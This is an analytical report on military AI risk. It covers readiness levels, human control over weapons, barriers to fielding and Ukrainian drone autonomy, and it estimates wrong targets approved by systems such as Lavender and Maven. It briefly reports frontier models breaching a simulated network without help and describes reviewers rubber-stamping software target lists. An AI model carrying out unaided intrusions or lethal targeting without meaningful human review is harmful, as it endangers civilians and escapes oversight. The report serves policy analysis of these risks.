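# Assessing near-term and advanced AI risks in military and security analysis

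## What the two kinds of risk are

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for tasks ranging from scheduling aircraft repairs to choosing targets. Analysts study two kinds of risk from it. Near-term risk is harm from the use, misuse or failure of AI systems that armed forces have already fielded (put into regular use in operational units) or have in funded development. Advanced-system risk is harm from more capable systems that must still overcome barriers to development or fielding.

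The Patriot air defence system is an example of near-term risk. In 2003 this semi-autonomous American weapon fired on friendly forces, and investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The weapon was already in service, and there were records of the harm to examine. An example of advanced-system risk would be a network that let a state track all of an opponent's missile submarines and mobile launchers in real time. The opponent might fear losing its nuclear forces in a first strike and so use them early. No state is known to have such a network, so an analyst has no accident reports and must argue from physics, engineering trends and how states behave under threat.

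Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) discuss both cases in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* and ask researchers to distinguish between the two kinds of risk. They wrote the paper at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### The CSET report of 2020

The CSET team read the 2020 research budget books of the US armed services and of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and asked what the work might lead to. They started with the technology, which included unmanned vehicles, information processing, decision support and targeting. They then identified seven military capabilities that the technology could improve: speed, precision, coordination, reach, persistence, lethality and endurance. Finally, they considered the effects on strategy, meaning deterrence, military effectiveness and interoperability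 (the ability of allied forces to work together).

Each capability mainly affects certain outcomes. Reach, persistence and lethality matter for deterrence, and precision matters for effectiveness in battle. Coordination and endurance affect both effectiveness and work with allies. Decision-support software, for example, adds speed by sifting data faster than a staff can, so a force can act sooner. This can strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor who expects to lose quickly may decide not to attack. But the same speed leaves less time to correct a misreading, and allies without the software may be unable to keep up.

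The method is useful because a critic can challenge one link at a time. It is easier to test whether a piece of software cuts a particular decision from minutes to seconds than whether AI will weaken deterrence. The method's weakness is that it relies on budget books, which describe what programme managers hope to build and are poor evidence that a system will work. Konaev and colleagues allow for this. They expect that many of the projects will never be completed, and that some of those that are will fail to scale or will go to units that rarely use them.

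That scepticism shapes their main finding about the short term, which is that the danger comes less from AI replacing humans than from systems that perform worse than expected and inexperienced users who misuse them. They attribute this misuse to over-eager adoption, in which commanders deploy a system before it can take context into account, its operators do not know how it fails, and a confrontation escalates further than either side intended.

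The CSET team call the evidence they cite about users contradictory and ask for research under operational conditions. In one series of simulated exercises, participants worked with a robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They lost trust in it when it made errors, and their confidence stayed lower even as its performance improved. In aviation studies, by contrast, operators came to accept a machine's answers without question as its decisions became harder for them to understand, a form of automation bias. The evidence does support the narrower claim that users often misjudge how far to rely on a machine, trusting it either too little or too much.

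The team therefore recommends that researchers, especially those who advise the Pentagon, be more explicit about how uncertain progress is in particular areas, such as autonomous ground combat vehicles. They should also distinguish the risks of technologies "already in the pipeline" from those of more advanced ones "likely to face development and fielding barriers". The Pentagon should run risk assessments and wargames on near-term systems and train units in how those systems fail. For the longer term, the team recommends building safety and security into research from the first design, agreeing common standards with allies, and pursuing talks on AI safety with China and Russia. In its assessment, most of the research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes.

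### Maturity rather than date

CSET defines "short-term" and "long-term" risks by whether a technology is in the pipeline and what obstacles remain, not by dates. A capability may stay in the long-term category for thirty years, or it may move to the short-term category in six months because one obstacle was removed.

Engineers have a standard way to describe maturity, the technology readiness level. NASA developed the scale in the 1970s and the Pentagon formally endorsed it in 2001. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) gives one version for hardware and a similar one for software. In outline:

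| Level | What the developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | They have formulated a practical application, still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical functions |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment, one that simulates the most important and most stressing conditions of use |
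| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the planned system works in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions |

What counts as a "relevant environment" depends on what the technology is for, so a level describes a technology in its intended use. Under the guidebook, assessors need data or accepted theory that covers the full range of intended uses. One or a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough proof.

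A single AI model can therefore be at two levels at once. For example, analysts might have used a model on missions for a year to mark surveillance drone photographs that show vehicles. They know its error rate, so for that job it is at level 9, and its risks are near-term. A contractor then proposes using the same model to command a swarm of armed drones against an enemy who is jamming their radio links. The model has done this only in a laboratory simulation, so for that job it is at perhaps level 3 or 4, and its risks belong with those of advanced systems. An analyst has to assess a capability, meaning what a given system can do for a given user on a given mission.

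The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) had reached a similar view about weapons. It called studying autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon "imprecise and potentially misleading", because one weapon may steer itself, find targets and monitor its own condition with quite different degrees of independence. It proposed assessing autonomy separately for each function.

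A working technology can still take years to field. A system may reach readiness level 9 in trials before the factory can make it in quantity (the Pentagon keeps a separate scale for manufacturing) or before any unit has learned to use it. Analysts call such obstacles fielding barriers.

The line between near-term and advanced is still unclear for some projects. "Funded development" includes projects at low levels of readiness, many of which will fail, and these face barriers just as advanced systems do. It makes sense to split such a project by function. Functions that its prototype has shown under realistic conditions count as near-term, and those that so far exist only in the contractor's proposal count as advanced.

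### Degrees of human control

A system's maturity is separate from its autonomy, though public debate often conflates the two. The first distinction is between decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or actions for a human to approve, and autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

Analysts distinguish three degrees of human control over weapons, which the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes using the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a chosen aircraft. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human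 out of the loop needs no human intervention after activation. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, covers both of the last two kinds.

These categories describe the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology. Some very autonomous weapons are therefore old and fairly simple. Konaev and colleagues, drawing on SIPRI's work, count at least 50 weapon systems worldwide that can engage targets without direct human involvement. Most protect ships, ground installations or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and they generally run by themselves only when a human could not react in time. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, so its risks are clearly near-term. Conversely, a program that could plan a whole campaign for a general to approve would be an advanced system, even though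 it would keep a human in the loop.

The degree of human control over a weapon also depends on more than its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to strike. A change of orders could quickly move such a weapon from one category to another. Some weapons, such as the Aegis naval defence system, can be switched between semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous modes. When an engagement lasts only seconds, a supervisor may not have time to intervene, even if the system allows it.

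American policy leaves room for all three degrees. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a separate note that this phrase does not mean a human in the loop. A commander who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch a weapon may satisfy it, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. The directive classifies weapons, so software that advises before anyone fires fits its scheme badly, and Just Security urges the Pentagon to say where such tools belong. Analysts should not wait for the answer, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop but may be adding very little judgement.

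### Artificial general intelligence

The most ambitious systems on the advanced side are called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and US law has not settled on one. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee is to form a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, and the Pentagon must publish a report on its findings by 31 January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

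In the same act, Congress dealt separately with the AI that the Pentagon buys and builds now. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a second team that is to write performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models. Congress thus made much the same division as the CSET researchers, with a slightly different boundary. A model that a company has built but no armed force yet uses is not "more advanced than any existing" system. It may still face every barrier to fielding, and for military purposes its risks remain those of an advanced system.

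AGI is a poor stand-in for the whole advanced category. A machine that only tracked submarines would lack general intelligence but could still upset the nuclear balance. A general-purpose model also creates near-term risk when a headquarters relies on it to summarise intelligence reports.

### Two errors to avoid

Analysts who blur the two kinds of risk can mistake a distant capability for a present one. Some observers have argued that undersea drones already make missile submarines vulnerable, a claim that Konaev and colleagues judged "likely overstated" given the drones of the time. Governments that accept such a claim may spend money defending against a threat that does not exist, or may become alarmed and put their nuclear forces on a more dangerous footing. Commanders can make the same mistake about their own equipment. An officer who relies on a system to do something it has done only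 in a laboratory is misusing it in the way the CSET team feared, and the officer's false belief about an advanced capability can then cause a near-term accident.

The opposite error is to dismiss a capability that is close. In 2017 SIPRI found that machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research, and thought deployment "unlikely in the near future" unless engineers solved certain verification problems. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a drone that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. SIPRI had hedged its forecast, and seven years is arguably not the near future. But a defence ministry that had treated learning weapons as a distant concern and stopped monitoring them would have had no tests, training or rules ready.

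The CSET report has aged in the same way. It stated in 2020 that "operational AI remains on the horizon", meaning AI for use in the field rather than the back office. Six years later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the Pentagon's timetable for a whole command devoted to autonomous warfare. The CSET report's test for sorting capabilities still works, but an analyst who relied on its examples would now put some capabilities in the wrong category.

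## Judging how close a capability is to use

Analysts can sort a military capability as near-term or advanced in five steps:

1. Name the system, its mission and its operator.
2. Grade the evidence that the system can do that mission.
3. Go through the barriers between a working system and regular use.
4. Ask which of those barriers would fall in a major war.
5. Place the capability, and state how confident the placement is.

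Following this order saves work. An analyst cannot tell which evidence is relevant before naming a mission, and may spend weeks on the procurement rules for a machine that does not work if they have not graded the evidence first.

### Naming the capability

The statement "Ukraine has AI drones" is too vague to classify. An analyst can check a more specific one, such as "the pilots of a Ukrainian brigade use a small drone with a guidance module to hit vehicles they have chosen, while Russian units jam the radio link." The description should include the conditions because they often determine the result. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to presume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. A drone that needs a clear signal from its operator is unproven in those conditions, even if it flies well on a test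 range.

How close a capability is to use depends partly on the operator, because armed forces differ in what they will accept. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Ukraine once took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system and now takes as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A drone that is near-term for Ukraine can therefore be years from regular use in the United States.

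Many sorting errors begin when an analyst treats "AI" as one thing. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. He separated three military uses: steering machines such as drones, interpreting information such as video, and coordinating whole operations. Each uses different hardware and matures at a different speed. A language model in a data centre may summarise a thousand reports well, but that is weak evidence of what AI can do on a small drone. Steckler found that models able to reason about a scene, when run on a drone's small computer, take far longer to reach a decision than a battle would allow.

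### Grading the evidence

Evidence comes in five grades. An announcement shows only that somebody intends to build or buy a system. A demonstration shows that the system worked at least once, usually under conditions its maker chose. An independent test shows that it worked when people with no stake in the result set the conditions. Limited use means some units rely on the system in real missions, and use at scale means many units do so routinely.

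A staged demonstration can look much like an independent test, and the difference is often whether anyone tried to make the system fail. US Marines fooled one AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, but the camera might have worked well in a demonstration where they just walked towards it. Analysts should ask who chose the target, the weather and the jamming, how many failed attempts the company left out of the video, and whether the opponent was free to use unexpected tactics.

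Evidence from real combat can also mislead if observers mislabel what happened. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from a Washington research institute, calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines by remote control. The attack was therefore good evidence for remote-controlled assaults but almost none for autonomous ones. Mission counts need the same care. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. These missions, which include supply runs and evacuations of wounded soldiers,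 show use at scale, but the count doesn't measure how much of the driving the robots' software did.

Vendors have a reason to exaggerate, and officials may have one too. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. A wartime leader's forecast may be right, but it counts as an announcement. Claims that run against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drone technology, described the state of swarming as "overstated". Buyers' behavior is even better evidence. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, which it would be unlikely to do if its drones could operate without them.

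### The eight barriers

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the barriers to fielding a capability into eight groups. He wrote his paper for the Carnegie Endowment after interviewing people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and Ukraine's armed forces, and used autonomous drones as his case study.

Technical problems come first, because a system has to work before it can be used. One of the hardest is a shortage of training data. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars still need help from remote staff. No armed force has similar data for a battlefield it has not yet fought on. Unmanned ships are worse than people at noticing whales, even though there are fewer obstacles at sea than on land.

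Industrial challenges arise in producing a system in quantity. American drone makers depend on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and cheaper chips. US rules limit Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes components "literally 100 times more expensive". American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian drone and electronics firm pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of the American equivalent.

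Testing and evaluating a complex aircraft takes years. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. An analyst who expected it to enter service a year after its first flight would have been wrong by five years. Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep testing as a barrier to deployment and modernise it. In May 2025 the Pentagon instead cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent, which may bring systems into service sooner but with more undiscovered faults.

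Cultural inertia is resistance to change inside the force, and Steckler saw it at first hand. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said that missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for either working alone. The Army drew a narrow lesson from this, and from 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that it treated as an extra sensor for the helicopter pilot. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024. The Army first resisted a new method and then refused to drop a poor version of it. The case also shows analysts that official reports can describe a capability that crews have stopped using.

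Bureaucratic processes are the rules for defining, buying and managing equipment. The Pentagon has recently abolished its slow formal system for setting requirements and merged many purchasing offices. Steckler doubts that merging offices will solve the problem. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a decade of delays and its costs have grown by $250 billion.

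Political obstacles come from Congress, companies and the public. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better suited to jamming, but congressional appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, and Google let the contract lapse.

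Integration means fitting a system into units that already have their own habits, equipment and duties. Commanders must keep drones out of the way of aircraft and artillery fire, and signals officers must stop friendly jammers from disabling the drones. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship captain who was unsure about using an AI software update in combat put off installing it, even though it was finished and available.

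Oversight constraints are delays caused by waiting for human approval. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that identifies a target in one second offers little advantage if the commander then takes an hour to approve the strike. A change of orders can remove much of this barrier overnight, which makes it the least predictable of the eight.

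Steckler says the groups of barriers overlap, and he doesn't weight them. Counting the remaining barriers is a poor way to judge how close a system is to use, since a single one can keep it out of service indefinitely. His list also fits hardware better than software. A program that ranks targets doesn't need propellers or rare earths, but it still needs testing, trust and someone to approve its recommendations.

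### What a major war would change

Steckler finds that a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of these barriers but not all. He expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall first. The United States, for example, set up its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Cultural barriers would take longer to fall. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video feed, and accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground.

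Other barriers would shrink without disappearing. More money and talent would go to technical problems, but they might not solve the hardest ones. Testing would speed up, though commanders would still refuse equipment that endangered their own troops, and this would favour cheap, simple systems over sophisticated ones. A country would still be unable to make some parts itself; Ukraine, after years of trying, still depends on Chinese components. Integration would also remain slow. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023. Although the F-16 was a mature aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for survival, the first ones did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

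These judgements come from history and interviews, and the history is mixed. American industry transformed itself in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare before the country entered. The government rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble caused more B-29 losses than enemy fire did. War may therefore turn an advanced-system risk into a near-term one by putting a system into service before it is fully tested. It makes sense to record two placements for each capability, one for present conditions and one for a major war, and to examine closely any capability where they differ.

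### Why some capabilities spread faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why armed forces adopt some technologies quickly and others slowly. According to the theory, a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. The financial demand is lower when the hardware is cheap and commercial firms already make it. Organisational change is harder when the technology alters what a service believes its main job to be, or threatens the standing of its leaders.

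Horowitz's standard example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was committed to battleships and at first used carriers mostly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for them. The United States and Japan had invested less in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike by itself. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, Horowitz applied the same reasoning to AI. He expected Project Maven to be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sifts drone video does not threaten senior officers' jobs. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, was a greater threat to existing careers, and the US military did not fund its production.

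The theory helps an analyst most before there is much evidence of use. It suggests that a cheap add-on for a drone that soldiers already fly will spread quickly, and that a swarm meant to replace a fighter squadron will spread slowly even if it works. Its weakness is measurement, so it is safer to use it for raising questions than for producing scores. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that Horowitz had used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility, and argued that size was a better guide. Horowitz himself warned that it can be hard to know whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried.

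*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies to reach its full value. Such technologies affect armed forces broadly but late. The first practical industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layout and given each machine its own motor.

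Ding and Dafoe disagree that a commercial technology such as AI will quickly narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, which Horowitz had presented as one possibility. The disagreement depends on whether adoption means first use or use throughout a military. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it lacked the engineers and industry to go much further, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. On this view, a state's first use of an AI weapon is weak evidence that it can use AI throughout its forces.

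Ding (2023) made the same distinction for China in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, telling the US Senate's intelligence committee that the country looks much weaker at spreading inventions than at inventing. In a later interview, Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said it was too early to judge how well China's military would adopt AI at scale. Steckler, however, writes that China has invested in the means of diffusion that the United States struggles with.

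A single application can spread in a year, while reorganising a whole force takes a generation. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes rapid change in battlefield technology, which is consistent with decades of delay in reorganising forces. Hearing aids used transistors within a decade of their invention, but telephone networks took much longer to adopt them. An analyst sorting one capability should expect the faster pace, but should be sceptical when someone cites that capability to forecast a transformed military.

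A CSET essay on revolutions in military affairs lists signs that the slower change has begun, including new doctrine that incorporates AI and testing methods good enough to assess systems in large numbers. When the essay was written, neither the United States nor China had altered its military organisation because of AI. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent reported on in 2026, is such a change, at least on paper.

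### Drones in Ukraine

The procedure can give three different answers about what looks like one technology in Ukraine's drones. The most mature capability is terminal guidance. A pilot flies a small drone towards a target and selects it on the video feed. Software on the drone locks on to the image, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS found that drones could lock on from about 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

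The Fourth Law sells a drone guidance module for $300. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units would want the module because it can lower the cost of reaching each target. Suppose a drone without it costs $500 and reaches its target 15 per cent of the time. A unit then needs an average of 6.7 drones (1 ÷ 0.15) to reach one target, at a cost of about $3,300. With the module, each drone costs $800 and reaches its target 75 per cent of the time, so the unit needs an average of 1.3 drones, at a cost of about $1,070.

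These figures are uncertain because CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had an interest in the answer, and does not describe a controlled trial. Reaching a target is also easier than destroying it, and CSIS notes that precision was not very high. But the module would be worth buying even if the figures were much too high, because in the example above it would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15 to only 24 per cent. An analyst can therefore be very confident that units will keep using terminal guidance and much less confident about how well it works.

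The use of AI in drones has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By August 2026, according to Steckler, many first-person-view drones included some AI. He also notes that automatic target recognition and terminal guidance have been in American weapons for decades, and that only their price and number are new. Some units have solved the jamming problem without AI by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable.

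Finding and choosing its own target is a different and harder capability for a drone. It must tell a working tank from a wreck and a soldier from a civilian, using a computer light enough to carry. The best object-detection models that fit on such computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. If that loss applied to the share of vehicles found, a model that finds 90 out of 100 in the laboratory would find about 63 from the air. In the Euromaidan Press article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described what exists as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and assisted navigation. Steckler likewise found that every unmanned system still needed at least one pilot.

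Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. The designs run on single-board computers of a kind that costs about $100. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using the city as a testing range to calibrate its guidance software. If he is right, the technology is in use but unfinished, and civilians are being harmed as it is developed. Together with the earlier reports of Russia's V2U drone, this evidence supports classifying operator-free target selection as near-term, with moderate confidence that it is in limited use. These reports give little indication of whether such drones choose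 correctly.

Drone swarms are further from use. In a true swarm, the drones would communicate, divide up the work and adapt when some were shot down. In March 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments. In August 2026, Steckler still described swarming as immature, vulnerable to jamming and controlled by at least one pilot. Several drones that share a map are useful to the pilot who launches them, but an analyst should not record them as an autonomous swarm.

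### The Replicator programme

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to deliver autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon promised "multiple thousands" of them, on land, at sea and in the air, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds. Even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000, that was less than half the target, and probably far less.

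The mix of deliveries was also disappointing. Most were Switchblades, small American drones that carry a warhead and crash into their target. Each costs roughly $100,000, enough to buy at least a hundred of the drones Ukraine typically uses. The Switchblade had also struggled in Ukraine because its early testing had not prepared it for such heavy jamming.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it spent the armed services' money and had to use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Steckler also cites a weak industrial base as a cause, and notes that units received the drones without new doctrine on how to use them. The shortfall had little to do with whether anybody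 could build a drone, so an analyst who had looked only at technology readiness would have predicted success.

Analysts should weigh Replicator against programs that delivered quickly. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a small American firm, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were flying it in combat against Iran less than a year later. The drone was simple, its design had already worked in war, and the military needed it immediately. The US Army has announced that its SkyFoundry partnership will produce and buy millions of drones within two to three years. Replicator is a reason to discount that number heavily, but LUCAS suggests that some useful drones may arrive on time.

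### Sorting five capabilities

In the final step, a capability counts as near-term only if the named operator already uses it or a funded project has shown it under realistic conditions. Announcements and staged demonstrations are not enough. The table applies this test to the public evidence as of the start of December 2026.

| Capability | Best evidence | Main barriers left | Placement | Confidence |
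|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted targeting: US staff approve targets that software has found and ranked | Use at scale, in the war with Iran | Testing, oversight | Near-term | High |
| Terminal guidance: a drone completes an attack on a target its pilot chose | Use at scale, in Ukraine | Technical (precision), industrial | Near-term | High |
| Autonomous swarms: drones share out targets under jamming with no pilot | Small experiments | Technical, integration, oversight | Advanced | Moderate; a war could shorten the wait |
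| Submarine-tracking drones: a network follows all of an opponent's missile submarines | No known system | Technical, industrial | Advanced | High for today, lower for later years |
| Autonomous cyber attack: a military unit sets a goal and an AI system breaks into a defended network unaided | Independent tests on simulated networks | Integration, oversight | Advanced | Low |

The cyber entry is the least certain. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without help, though the network had no active defenders. An attack program needs no factory, and a military unit could start using one without any visible sign. Armed forces also keep such work secret, so a lack of public evidence is a much weaker reason to think the capability is not in use than it would be for a fleet of drones. A defence ministry could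 reasonably keep the entry where it is and still prepare its own networks as if the capability were already in use.

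## Measuring errors and misuse in systems already in use

AI-assisted targeting is already in regular use, so analysts can estimate the harm it does from records of what happened. One formula organises the work:

Wrong recommendations approved = number of recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

The error rate here is the share of recommendations that are wrong. If software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and reviewers miss 40 per cent of the wrong ones, commanders will approve 20 wrong targets (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4). Splitting the total this way shows where a fix would help. Engineers can lower the error rate, for example, but extra reviewers make no difference if they approve everything they see.

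### Lavender in Gaza

The fullest public figures concern Lavender, software that Israel's military has reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. They come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on Israeli officers' own talks and writings, explains that such software starts with people the military already suspects, finds what they have in common, and searches surveillance data for others like them. The shared features may include belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though civilians fleeing a bombardment also change addresses.

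According to the officers, Lavender flagged 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers act on Lavender's results without examining the evidence behind them. A 10 per cent error rate implies that the software wrongly flagged 3,700 people.

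One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or about two hours each for a hundred reviewers. At an hour per person, the same hundred reviewers would need 37 ten-hour days. The 20-second check could catch a woman whom the software had flagged by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged were women, and reviewers caught all of them and nobody else, they would miss 90 per cent of the errors and approve 3,330 wrong targets.

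That number is not an estimate of deaths, because the military may not have attacked everyone it approved, and its strikes also killed people whom nobody had flagged. Two of the officers said that the rules at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike based on a correct recommendation could therefore kill more civilians than one based on a wrong recommendation. An analyst needs a separate estimate of bystander deaths, because 1,000 strikes on correctly identified militants would kill 2,000 civilians if each killed two bystanders on average.

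The 10 per cent figure is uncertain too. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which puts the number wrongly flagged between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The choice of threshold matters more. The officers said that when they ran short of targets they lowered the score needed for an attack, and that under broader definitions of a Hamas operative the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold may be much too low for a looser one. Lowering the threshold was misuse, since the software was working as designed and commanders changed how they used it to get more targets. A person who had worked with Lavender's developers also said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as Hamas operatives, so the sample could have counted some civilians as correctly flagged.

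Analysts should also check which error rate a source is quoting. Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants, and software flagged 90 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 27,000 militants and 22,700 other people, so 46 per cent of its recommendations would be wrong. The developer could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the figure to use in the formula is 46 per cent.

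Israel's military, the IDF, rejects much of the officers' account. It denies using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, that analysts must verify each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly consider such tools only a "very preliminary" part of the targeting process.

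The denial that any such AI exists is hard to accept, because Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". How carefully people checked the results is harder to settle. If analysts verified each target and missed only 10 per cent of the errors, they would have approved 370 wrong targets rather than thousands. The officers' testimony is better evidence of what some analysts did than the military's directives, which set out what they should have done. But the officers are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the systems. An analyst should report the whole range of possible errors and explain that the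 number depends mainly on the quality of review.

### Maven in Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders use it. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

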